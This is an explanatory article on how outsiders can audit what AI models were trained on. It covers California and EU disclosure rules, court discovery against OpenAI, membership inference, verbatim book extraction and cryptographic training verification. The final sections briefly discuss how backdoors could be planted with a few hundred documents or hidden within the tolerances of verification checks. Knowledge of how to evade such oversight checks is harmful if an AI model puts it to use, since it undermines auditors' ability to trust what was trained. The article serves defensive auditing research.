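xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect. In January 2026 it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in early March. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". Bernal's ruling left the constitutional questions open, because it decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

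xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. It makes three arguments, according to Popular AI. The first is that the law compels the company to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, so California should have to meet the strictest constitutional test by showing a compelling purpose and a rule closely fitted to it. xAI also considers the law too vague, and argues that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. In its reply brief it added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

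California responds that the summaries are factual information about a product, like many disclosures governments require of businesses, so a less demanding test applies. It argues that the information helps people compare systems and work out where biases or limitations come from. On trade secrets, its lawyers replied that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

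Both xAI and California have a weak point in their dispute over the state's training data disclosure law. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI wrote in its opening brief that the only interest California had originally put forward was "consumer curiosity", and that the lower court had agreed this was not enough. California now relies on broader benefits, including the detection of bias, but LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, points out that the statute doesn't require companies to report on bias or on what they do about it. xAI's difficulty is that it has already posted a disclosure naming broad groups of sources. If that satisfies the law, it is hard to see which secret xAI has lost, though if it doesn't, xAI has reason to ask how much more the state can demand.

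The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026, and one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force. LawAI warns that if the court accepted xAI's reading of the First Amendment, the ruling would also call into question newer state laws on AI safety and perhaps ordinary financial and environmental disclosures.

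California defends its law partly by stressing how little detail it requires, so the state could win the case and still leave auditors with pages like OpenAI's.

### The European summary

The European Union asks for more. Under Article 53 of its AI Act, anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The duty covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, and it applies to open models too. It took effect in August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. In July 2025 the European Commission published a compulsory form, whose main requirements are these:

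| Part of the training data | What the developer must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size | One of three broad ranges each for text, images, audio and video | The exact total and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" one, and a link if available | The names of smaller ones |
| Pages it crawled itself | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Other domains, and all individual pages and works |
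| Licensed material | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images and so on | The licensors and the works |
| Other private datasets | The names of publicly known ones, and a general description of the rest | The names of those not publicly known |
| Users' data | Whether the developer used any, and from which products | The amount |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it, if they are on the market | Detailed information about unreleased models |

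A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used. For a developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text, the cut-off would be 300 billion tokens, so a collection of more than two million books, at 100,000 words each, could go unnamed.

The rule on domain names seems to require more disclosure. If a company's own crawl covered as many domains as C4 (15.9 million), it would have to list the 10% with the most text, or about 1.6 million. Those might account for most of the crawl, but a patients' forum or a local newspaper could easily be left out. The rule also exempts pages taken from someone else's public crawl, because these count as a public dataset. Most of the training mix for Olmo 3 came from Common Crawl. On this form, a developer could cover all such pages by naming Common Crawl and describing how it selected them.

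The wording also leaves developers room to argue. The Commission's form calls for a list of domains, but its explanatory notice describes presenting that list "in a summarised narrative form". Soon after publication, Bertuzzi (2025) noted in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was also unclear whether the 10% applied to each type of content separately, such as text or images, or to all content together. The European Commission's *General FAQ* supports the stricter reading, since it tells rights holders they will receive a list of the top 10% of all domains scraped.

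OpenAI and xAI did not name the domains, and gave only categories of sites. In the space for domain names in its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the most relevant ones include academic and patent repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and "region-specific portals". xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), published two months earlier, lists nearly the same categories in the same order. Both companies also describe their data as "multilingual, with strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages". The companies are supposed to be protecting valuable differences between their corpora, but these descriptions are nearly interchangeable.

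OpenAI names Common Crawl but not which releases it used, while xAI names no public dataset and refers only to publicly available sources on the internet. xAI ticked "yes" for text and images when asked whether it had commercial licences from rights holders. OpenAI ticked "other" and described "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives. Both gave the size of their text data as more than 10 trillion tokens, the top range on the form. That range would include Apertus, at 15 trillion tokens, as well as a corpus ten times larger.

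OpenAI's documents give a period of approximately March 2013 to May 2026 for the material its crawler collected, but the company was founded in December 2015. Either someone else collected the earliest pages or the dates refer to something other than collection. In California, OpenAI reported that it began collecting data in about 2018. There may be an innocent explanation, such as different definitions of "collecting", but an auditor would need the underlying records to find it.

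The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office may check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but the Commission says it will not check whether the company trained on a particular work.

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin have been grading developers' public summaries. They had found 39 when enforcement began, and none named the specific websites its developer had crawled, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most companies mentioned Common Crawl without identifying the version. The documents were also hard to find. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page about the AI Act, apart from its model documentation.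 The researchers also objected to wording such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, because a reader can't tell whether Microsoft used it.

By early December they had found 80 summaries, and they listed another 46 models that they believed needed one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. That list is preliminary, since a summary for one model can sometimes cover another. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, where they publish the grades, gives separate marks for transparency and usefulness:

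| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | A | A+ |
| Apertus | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Small differences here probably mean little, because Grok 4.5, which names no datasets, gets a better mark for usefulness than Astra. The gap between the top two and the rest is more informative because it shows that a developer can complete the form well, at least if it has decided to be open about its data.

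Enforcement has had some effect on how many companies publish. In August the Dublin researchers had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December their list also included Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with European copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It approached developers that had published no summary or had ignored earlier informal questions. These requests may produce better answers than the public forms have, but the answers will go to the regulator.

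### Would a complete list be enough?

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare these laws to nutrition labels and argue that the people who designed the laws have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. Orr goes further and doubts that disclosing more of a dataset's contents would achieve much, because the contents reveal little about why someone chose them. Those reasons determine whose data gets in and whose interests the company protects.

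Web crawlers are one of Orr's examples. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or decide which to collect first. Such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr also argues that people build datasets by trial and error, then document them as if they had followed a tidy plan, so readers don't learn that other decisions were possible.

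How much this matters depends on the audit. A photographer who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular picture needs an accurate list of the training data, but not the reasons for what it contains. Neither California nor the EU requires such a list, so for copyright the missing detail is still the main problem. Orr is right about audits of bias. Olmo 3's developers used a quality classifier to decide which web pages to repeat, and a list of the surviving pages would not show whose writing the classifier had given low scores.

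However, it would be hard to meet Orr's demand through another published form. A company required to publish its reasons will presumably publish respectable ones, as tidy as the documentation Orr criticises. The filtering code, the results of discarded experiments and the messages staff wrote at the time are better evidence. Companies rarely volunteer this material, but a court can order them to produce it in a lawsuit.

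### Inspecting the data in The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train their models. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, a process called discovery. Here that evidence included the training data. OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers and experts search the data under controlled conditions, but did not have to publish it or hand over a copy.

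In a parallel case, brought against OpenAI by a group of book authors, the parties agreed to tight conditions. The authors' representatives would inspect the data in a secured room, on a secured computer without internet access. They could take notes but could not copy the training data into them. Rules like these meet most of the objections to disclosure, because competitors see nothing, personal details stay on the secured computer, and attackers learn nothing about the filters.

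OpenAI gave the Times and the Daily News, which had brought a similar suit, two virtual machines (simulated computers running on larger ones). The newspapers had to search for their articles using only the storage and computing power of these machines. In a November 2024 letter to the court, the newspapers' lawyers reported that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of that month.

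On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the team's programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names. The newspapers' lawyers told the court that without these, the material could not be used to work out where OpenAI had used the newspapers' articles, and that a week's work had to be redone. They said they had no reason to believe the erasure was deliberate. They also argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own datasets with its own tools.

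OpenAI gave a different account. It wrote that the plaintiffs had asked for a change to the machine's configuration, which removed the folder structure and some file names from one drive. It said the drive was meant for temporary storage and that the plaintiffs had apparently saved results there without backing them up. It saw no reason to think that any files had been lost.

Whichever account is right, the newspapers' team was examining OpenAI on machines that OpenAI controlled, and an engineer could undo the team's work by accident. An auditor in that position would want backups outside the developer's control and a log of every change to the machines. Having OpenAI run the searches would have saved time, but the newspapers would have had to trust it to choose the right datasets and report the matches accurately, and agree with it on what counted as a match.

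Discovery is also slow. In January 2026, two years after the Times sued, the parties were still arguing over evidence. That month, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The plaintiffs wanted to see whether the chatbot had reproduced their articles.

A court can order more access than California's law or the EU's form provides, but only for the parties to a case and only on the questions in dispute. The newspapers had reason to search for their own articles but not for planted documents or patients' records. Confidentiality rules can also stop the people who inspected the data from telling others what they found.

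## Can an auditor find out what is in the data by questioning the model?

Few auditors can get a court order, but many can use the model, and its output depends on the text it trained on. A model's answer to "Did you train on this book?" is not evidence, because the weights contain no list of documents. A good summary of the book isn't evidence either. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed to ChatGPT's summaries of their work, but *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model could learn enough for a summary from other web pages about the book, such as its Wikipedia article.

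The auditor needs a trace that only the text itself would leave. Researchers have mostly looked for one in the probabilities a model assigns to each token.

### Scoring a single text

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training corpus. It relies on a model's tendency to predict text from its pretraining data slightly better than similar text it didn't train on.

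To test a document, the auditor runs it through the model and records the probability p of each token given the tokens before it. The score is the average of −log p over the tokens, the same penalty that pretraining lowers, so a low score means the model predicted the document well. The auditor then sets a threshold. If the threshold is 2.5, a document that scores 2.2 counts as "seen" and one that scores 2.9 as "not seen".

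Some texts, such as standard legal notices, score low whether or not the model trained on them. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to correct for this. Min-K% averages over only the least predictable tokens. Other methods compare the score with a second model's score, or with the size of the text after ordinary compression. All of these methods need token probabilities, so the auditor must have at least grey-box access.

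Two rates measure how well such a test works. The true positive rate is the share of members (documents in the corpus) that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Loosening the test's threshold raises both rates.

A low false positive rate can still produce mostly false accusations. Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 1%, and an auditor runs it on 10,000 documents, of which 100 are members:

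| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,801 |

The test flags 149 documents and is wrong about 99 of them, about two in three, because non-members far outnumber members. If 5,000 of the documents had been members, it would have flagged 2,500 correctly and only 50 wrongly. So the auditor can't tell how likely a flag is to be correct without some idea of how many documents are members, which is often what the audit is meant to find out.

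### The model nobody can train

That example assumed a false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues argue that an outsider can't establish one for a commercial model. If D is the training corpus and x is the disputed text, the rate that matters in a dispute is

false positive rate = Pr[score(f, x) < threshold], where f is a model trained on D without x.

The probability that x is classified as "seen" when the model was trained without it depends on the randomness of training, since two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. To estimate it, the auditor would have to retrain the model without x, preferably many times, and count how often x was still classified as "seen". An outsider has neither the corpus nor the code, and the training runs would be prohibitively expensive even for someone who had both.

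Researchers usually estimate the test's false-alarm rate by running it on other texts that the model can't have seen. Zhang and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. Suppose that half of all models trained without a text x would happen to predict x very well, but none would predict the other texts that well. The estimated false-alarm rate would be 0%, although the true rate for x is 50%. The example is artificial, but an auditor with a single finished model can't rule out such a case.

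A more practical difficulty is finding suitable texts for the comparison. Many early tests used old texts as members and texts published after the model's training as non-members. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, did this with Wikipedia articles from before and after 2023. Min-K% achieved an AUC of about 70% on it. The AUC is the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen member as more likely to be in the training data than a randomly chosen non-member, so 50% is no better than guessing.

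Maini and colleagues repeated the test with the Pythia models, whose corpus, the Pile, is public. The Pile's makers had held back a random part of it, so the team could compare Wikipedia text inside and outside the training data without any difference in date. The AUC fell to about 50%. The team then compared the held-back Wikipedia text with articles from after 2023. The models had trained on neither, yet the AUC was 70% again, so Min-K% had been detecting the age of the articles.

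Choosing texts from just before and just after the training cutoff reduces this problem, but Zhang and colleagues find other faults with the method. Developers' stated cutoff dates aren't always accurate. A developer may also have collected a website long before the cutoff, in which case the corpus contains none of the site's latest pages, even if it contains thousands of older ones.

### Testing a whole collection

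A novelist usually wants to know about a whole book, and a publisher about a whole archive. Maini and colleagues therefore propose testing many texts together, so that weak signals can add up. Their method, dataset inference, has four steps:

1. The owner supplies the suspect texts and a comparison set of similar texts that the developer can't have had, such as unpublished drafts.
2. The auditor splits both sets in half and computes many different membership scores for every text.
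3. Using the first halves, the auditor fits a formula that gives more weight to the scores that best separate the two sets. This is necessary because no single score worked on all twenty parts of the Pile.
4. The auditor applies the formula to the second halves and tests whether the suspect texts look more "seen" on average.

The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had not trained on the suspect texts. With 1,000 texts, the method gave p-values below 0.1 for every part of the Pile that the models had trained on, and above 0.5 when both sets came from the held-back data. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient, since it allows a false accusation in one in ten cases where the model had not trained on the texts.

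The method also needs a comparison set that differs from the suspect texts only in having been unavailable to the developer. Drafts are a doubtful choice because a finished article is usually more polished than its drafts. Zhang and colleagues also object that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of the books would still predict the "Harry Potter" version better than a "Leo Osborne" draft, because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles use the published name. Comparing the two versions would falsely suggest that the model had trained on the novel.

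*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, November 2026) proposed a method meant to identify individual training documents as well. It splits each document into passages and combines several membership scores for each passage. It then adds up the evidence so that a few very suspicious passages can outweigh many neutral ones, and ranks the document's total against those of documents known not to be in the training data.

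On scientific papers from the Pile, with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the method identified 15.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.2% for the plain prediction score. But in the earlier example of 100 members among 10,000 documents, the new method would still flag about 16 documents correctly and 99 wrongly.

The method worked much better on collections. When half the papers in a collection were members, it detected a difference from the non-members in about 75% of collections of 30 papers and in all collections of 100. But when Niu and colleagues used it to list members with at most 10% expected errors, the list included fewer than 10% of the members. Even when every paper in a collection was a member, the list included only about 11% to 13% of them. A publisher could therefore learn that a developer had used its archive without learning which articles were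 used.

Post-training data can be easier to detect, perhaps because models often train on it several times. After a small Llama model was trained on two passes through 89,732 medical questions and answers, the method identified 53% of the training records at a false positive rate of 1%. That could help an auditor check whether a company had tuned its medical chatbot on patients' conversations.

To use this method, the auditor would need token probabilities, some documents already known to be members or non-members, and other non-members for calibration. The disagreement with Zhang and colleagues is mainly about the calibration set. Niu and colleagues prove limits on the method's errors, but the proofs assume that the calibration documents are interchangeable with the suspect documents that the model did not train on. This assumption held for the Pile because its makers had chosen the held-back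 papers at random. When the team deliberately put too many long answers in the medical calibration set, the share of false identifications rose above the 10% limit in some collections. A commercial developer could solve the problem by setting aside a random sample before training, but the auditor would then have to trust the developer's account of what it had set aside.

### The O'Reilly books

In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested three OpenAI models for signs that they had been trained on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, the technical publisher that O'Reilly founded. The first 1,500 characters of every chapter, and all of chapters one and four, were free to read online, while the rest was behind a paywall. Signs of the paywalled text would therefore suggest that OpenAI had obtained it without permission.

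They used a multiple-choice quiz, which doesn't require the model's probabilities for the text. For each paragraph, the model had to pick the original from four versions, three of them paraphrases by another company's model. The team repeated the question with the options in all 24 possible orders, then compared each model's results on books from before and after its training cutoff. The figures below are AUCs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

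| Model | Paywalled text | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% (60–96%) | 64% (36–93%) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 56% (28–83%) | 55% (20–84%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% (28–77%) | 64% (39–86%) |

Only GPT-4o's results on the paywalled text differ clearly from chance. The AUC of 82% comes from comparing 19 older books with five newer ones, and it means the older book had the higher quiz score in about 78 of the 95 possible pairs. With so few newer books, one or two unusual ones could change the result considerably, which is why the interval is so wide.

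The comparison also has the problem of dates. The team argues that changes in language over time are unlikely to explain the result, since GPT-4o Mini has the same training cutoff as GPT-4o and scored close to chance. This supports their view but doesn't prove it, because GPT-4o Mini is smaller and may be worse than GPT-4o both at remembering books and at picking up clues to their age.

Rosenblat and colleagues call their finding preliminary. They suggest that OpenAI probably trained on the books deliberately, and they note that all of the books were in LibGen, a pirate library. But they also say that users might have pasted excerpts into ChatGPT. The result would justify asking OpenAI for its records, but it's too uncertain to replace them.

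The quiz will probably become less useful as models improve. On books they could not have seen, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the original 31% of the time, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-4o picked it 78% of the time. The better a model is at recognising human writing in general, the less its score can rise from having memorised the book.

### Markers chosen at random

Zhang and colleagues' objection doesn't apply if the owner prepares the comparison before training. Suppose a newspaper makes a list of 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, and hides it in the code of an article's web page, where a crawler will collect it but readers won't see it. After the developer releases a model, an auditor ranks all 1,000 strings by how well the model predicts them.

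If the model did not train on the published string, nothing distinguishes that string from the other 999, and it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The probability that it comes k-th or better among N candidates is therefore

p = k/N.

If the string came third, p would be 3/1,000, or 0.003. The auditor doesn't need to know anything about the corpus or train a second model, because the randomness comes from the newspaper's draw.

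The newspaper would need dated proof of that draw. It would also have to report every marker it tested, because if it planted markers in 300 articles and the model had trained on none of them, about one would still rank third or better by chance. A developer's cleaning software might remove hidden text, so the model could train on an article without its marker. The biggest limitation is that nobody can plant a marker in a corpus after the developer has collected it.

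Watermarking hides the random choice in the wording instead. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the owner publishes text with more green words than usual. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up a slight preference for green words. Zhang and colleagues report that auditors can detect this preference when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. In a post-training dataset, 5% is a small amount of text, but in a corpus the size of Apertus's it would be 750 billion tokens, far more than any author or newspaper could supply.

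Some documents already contain suitable random strings. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek et al., 2026) uses file hashes, shortened web links and cryptocurrency addresses, which are common in code and on discussion sites. Because their formats are public, an auditor can generate as many equally plausible alternatives as needed, even after the model is finished.

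The team took 100 real identifiers from each suspect dataset and generated 127 alternatives for each. If the model had not trained on the dataset, the real identifiers' ranks among their alternatives should be spread evenly from top to bottom. The team tested three Pythia models and an early OLMo model. All 31 tests on data the models had trained on gave p-values below 0.01, and all seven tests on data they had not trained on gave p-values above 0.01. Seven tests are far too few to measure a false positive rate of 1%, so the case for the method rests mainly on the mathematics.

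That mathematics holds only if the alternatives follow exactly the same pattern as the real strings. When Rossi and colleagues generated alternatives with the wrong mix of capital and small letters, the test produced false alarms. The same file hash may also appear on a project's own site, in a forum and in several archives, so a positive result shows that the model trained on some page containing it, but not necessarily on the suspect dataset. The test also can't be used on text that lacks such strings, and a novel is unlikely to contain any file hashes.

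### Passages recovered word for word

The most persuasive evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces from memory. Even if a model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, it would produce a 50-token passage (about 37 words) only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). For ordinary prose that the model has never seen, the probability is so small that coincidence is not a serious explanation. The passage must be distinctive, and the auditor's prompt must not contain it, because the model could then simply copy it.

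In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much of 200 books could be recovered from 14 models. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, starting a new passage every ten characters. They counted a passage as recovered if this probability was at least 0.1%.

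They checked that threshold on books published in 2025, after Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 models. Only copyright notices and popular quotations reached it. In one novel, the most probable other passage had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion.

The results for older books varied widely. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. The team got it to generate the entire 304-page Harry Potter book, with differences mostly in details such as spacing and capital letters.

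Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, looked for the same book in four commercial products in August and September 2025. They counted only long, nearly verbatim stretches, and recovered these shares of the book:

| Model | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

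These figures don't rank the models by how much they memorised, because the team used different settings for each and didn't try to find the maximum. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure may reflect OpenAI's safeguards more than what the weights contain. Harry Potter was also exceptional. The team tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. All four models are now old, and newer ones may give different results.

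Lawyers have taken an interest in such findings, so it matters how researchers count matches. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 study of three adapted commercial models, reported that they could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) disputes that number and says people considering lawsuits had asked about citing the study. The study counted any match of five words or more, whereas researchers in the field usually require about 37. It also generated a hundred versions of each excerpt, roughly a hundred times as much text as the book contains, and compared every version with the whole book. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" could easily turn up by chance in that much text.

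The prompts in that study were detailed summaries of the excerpts and often contained phrases from the book. The researchers removed matching phrases of five words or more, but Cooper argues that the summaries could still have given away some of the wording. The study also didn't test books that the models could not have seen, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is coincidence. Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, hundreds of words long, are genuine. An auditor could rely on those passages without accepting the claim about nearly a whole book.

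Even a genuine passage doesn't identify the copy that the model trained on. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a model that did not train on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It reproduced parts of the book, but these were famous quotations that appear all over the web, including lines from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A passage also doesn't show whether the developer bought the book or pirated it, the distinction that mattered in the authors' case against Anthropic.

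### When the test finds nothing

A strong positive result can show that a text, or a close copy of it, was in the corpus. A negative result is much harder to interpret. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, a collection of pirated books that included all 200 books in Cooper and colleagues' study. For most of those books, the team could recover less than 2% of the text from Llama 3.1 70B, the model that had memorised the most.

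The result can also depend on how the auditor asks. The team could recover about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from that model with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. An auditor who had stopped at 50 tokens would have badly underestimated how much of the novel the model had memorised. Even so, the team could not recover some passages at any prompt length it tried.

Statistical tests have the same weakness. Rossi and colleagues treat a high p-value as inconclusive, and Niu and colleagues' method missed most of the papers in a collection even when the model had trained on all of them. A model may have trained on a document only once, among billions of others, and kept no trace that current methods can find.

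Books3 includes *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books for training. Cooper and colleagues could recover less than 0.4% of the novel from any of the models they tested. The result would have been much the same if Meta had left the novel out of its corpus.

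## Can a developer prove what it trained on without publishing it?

A developer knows what is in its corpus or can find out, as Meta could have done by looking up *Sandman Slim* in its own files. The hard part is giving outsiders a reason to believe the developer's answer without handing them the data. Cryptographers have worked on similar problems for decades, and researchers have recently adapted their tools to neural network training.

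### Fixing the corpus with one fingerprint

The basic tool is a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes a dataset without revealing it. A developer can make one with a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. A program computes a cryptographic hash of every document, much as LAION did for its images. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left. This hash, the root, is typically 32 bytes long, however large the corpus. Changing even a comma in one document changes that document's hash and every hash above it, up to the root. A developer that publishes the root before training therefore can't swap documents afterwards without the new root failing to match the published one.

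The root also lets the developer prove that a particular document is in the corpus. The developer hands over the document and its partner hash at each level of the tree. The auditor hashes the document, joins the result to the first partner, hashes again and continues upwards. If the final result equals the published root, the document was in the committed corpus, because nobody has a practical way to construct a false path. Since each level halves the number of hashes, the number of partners grows very slowly with the size of the corpus:

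log₂ 17,000,000,000 ≈ 34

For 17 billion documents, the proof consists of 34 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

Absence is harder to prove. If the developer sorts the documents by hash before building the tree, it can show that a document is missing by revealing the two adjacent entries between which its hash would fall. The auditor also needs assurance that the entire list is in order, since a dishonest developer could hide a document by putting it in the wrong place. The proof covers only one exact sequence of characters. A copy of a novel with a different copyright page has a different hash, so the developer could truthfully prove that the publisher's file is absent after training on almost every word of it.

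To rule out near-copies, someone would have to search every document under the root for approximate matches, with methods like those used on open corpora, and show that the search was complete. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) leaves to future research how to verify that a model did not train on a given dataset.

Even a perfect commitment describes only the data, so a developer could publish the root of a clean corpus and train on something else. The auditor therefore needs evidence that connects the committed documents to the final weights.

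### Keeping a record of training

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to link a model to its training data, so that a company in an ownership dispute could show it had trained the model itself and not stolen it. During training, the company logs checkpoints, signatures of the data, and a list of the documents in each batch (the group a model processes before each adjustment of its weights). A verifier picks a checkpoint, trains from it on the logged batches, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from stolen weights to a plausible log would take at least as much computing as training the model.

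Other researchers soon found ways to forge a log with less computation. A forger could choose supposedly random starting weights that were already close to the stolen ones, or design documents that pushed the weights in the desired direction. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) is one of the papers on these attacks.

An auditor of training data also faces a different opponent, because a thief wants to save computing power, while a developer hiding a pirated library may be willing to use a lot of it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a protocol designed with this developer in mind. The developer gives the verifier a "training transcript" containing the data, the code and settings, and checkpoints saved at regular intervals. The verifier then tests whether the transcript could have produced the model.

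The protocol first stops the developer from choosing the starting weights or the order of the documents. A program computes a random seed, s, from the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, and r is a short number the developer can choose in order to run several experiments on the same data. A public procedure turns the seed into starting weights and a shuffled order. Changing one character in one document produces an unrelated seed and a completely different order. The developer can't write a document to push the weights in a particular direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when the model reaches that document. It also can't practically find a second, less objectionable dataset that fits the same run.

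The next test relies on a model predicting a document unusually well just after training on it, an effect that gradually fades. The verifier computes the average prediction penalty on documents held back from training and subtracts the penalty on the document in question. In an honest transcript, this difference jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document. Choi and colleagues found the jump in a small GPT-2 model they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and in Pythia models with up to a billion weights. They estimate that checking 1% of the documents this way would take about 1.3% as much computing as the training run.

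A more reliable and much more expensive test is to repeat part of the training. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the listed documents in the listed order, and compares the resulting weights, Ŵ, with the developer's next checkpoint, W. The stretch passes if

distance between Ŵ and W ÷ average distance the weights moved during the stretch < ε

where ε is a small tolerance.

The team tested this by simulating a fraud. It secretly added 5% extra text, taken from the code-sharing site GitHub, to one of the 18 stretches of its GPT-2 training run. The memory test missed the fraud because a verifier can't test documents that nobody has declared. But the weights had moved suspiciously far during that stretch, and when the team repeated the training without the extra text, it got different weights.

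### How many reruns are enough?

Repeating all the training would cost as much as the original, so the verifier has to sample. If a share f of the stretches is false and the verifier repeats n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false stretch is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the stretches are false and the verifier reruns 300 at random, the chance that at least one rerun covers a false stretch is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the training run has 10,000 stretches, the 300 reruns take about 3% of the original computation. The verifier must choose which stretches to rerun after receiving the transcript, or the developer could falsify only the ones that nobody will check.

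If one of the 10,000 stretches were false, the verifier would probably miss it. Rerunning 300 stretches gives a 3% chance of including the false one, and a 95% chance would take 9,500 reruns. For a corpus the size of Apertus's, one stretch would contain 1.5 billion tokens, or more than a million documents of average length, and about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches, and therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

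Their protocol also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data during training, so nobody can fix the data and its order beforehand. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning was the last step in making Olmo 3 and is common in commercial models.

Even an honest rerun doesn't reproduce the weights exactly. Chips round numbers, so the order of additions affects the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 makes no difference. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which it rounds to 1,010. A training chip divides its sums among many parallel processes, which can finish in a different order on each run. The tolerance ε allows for these differences, but a dishonest developer could exploit it. Choi and colleagues warn that someone could insert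 a backdoor with changes to the weights too small for their tests to detect.

Developers can instead force the chips to add in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters (effectively the same as weights) on eight chips. But for one common way of splitting a large model among chips, fixed-order settings reduce the bandwidth between the chips by 64% to 89%.

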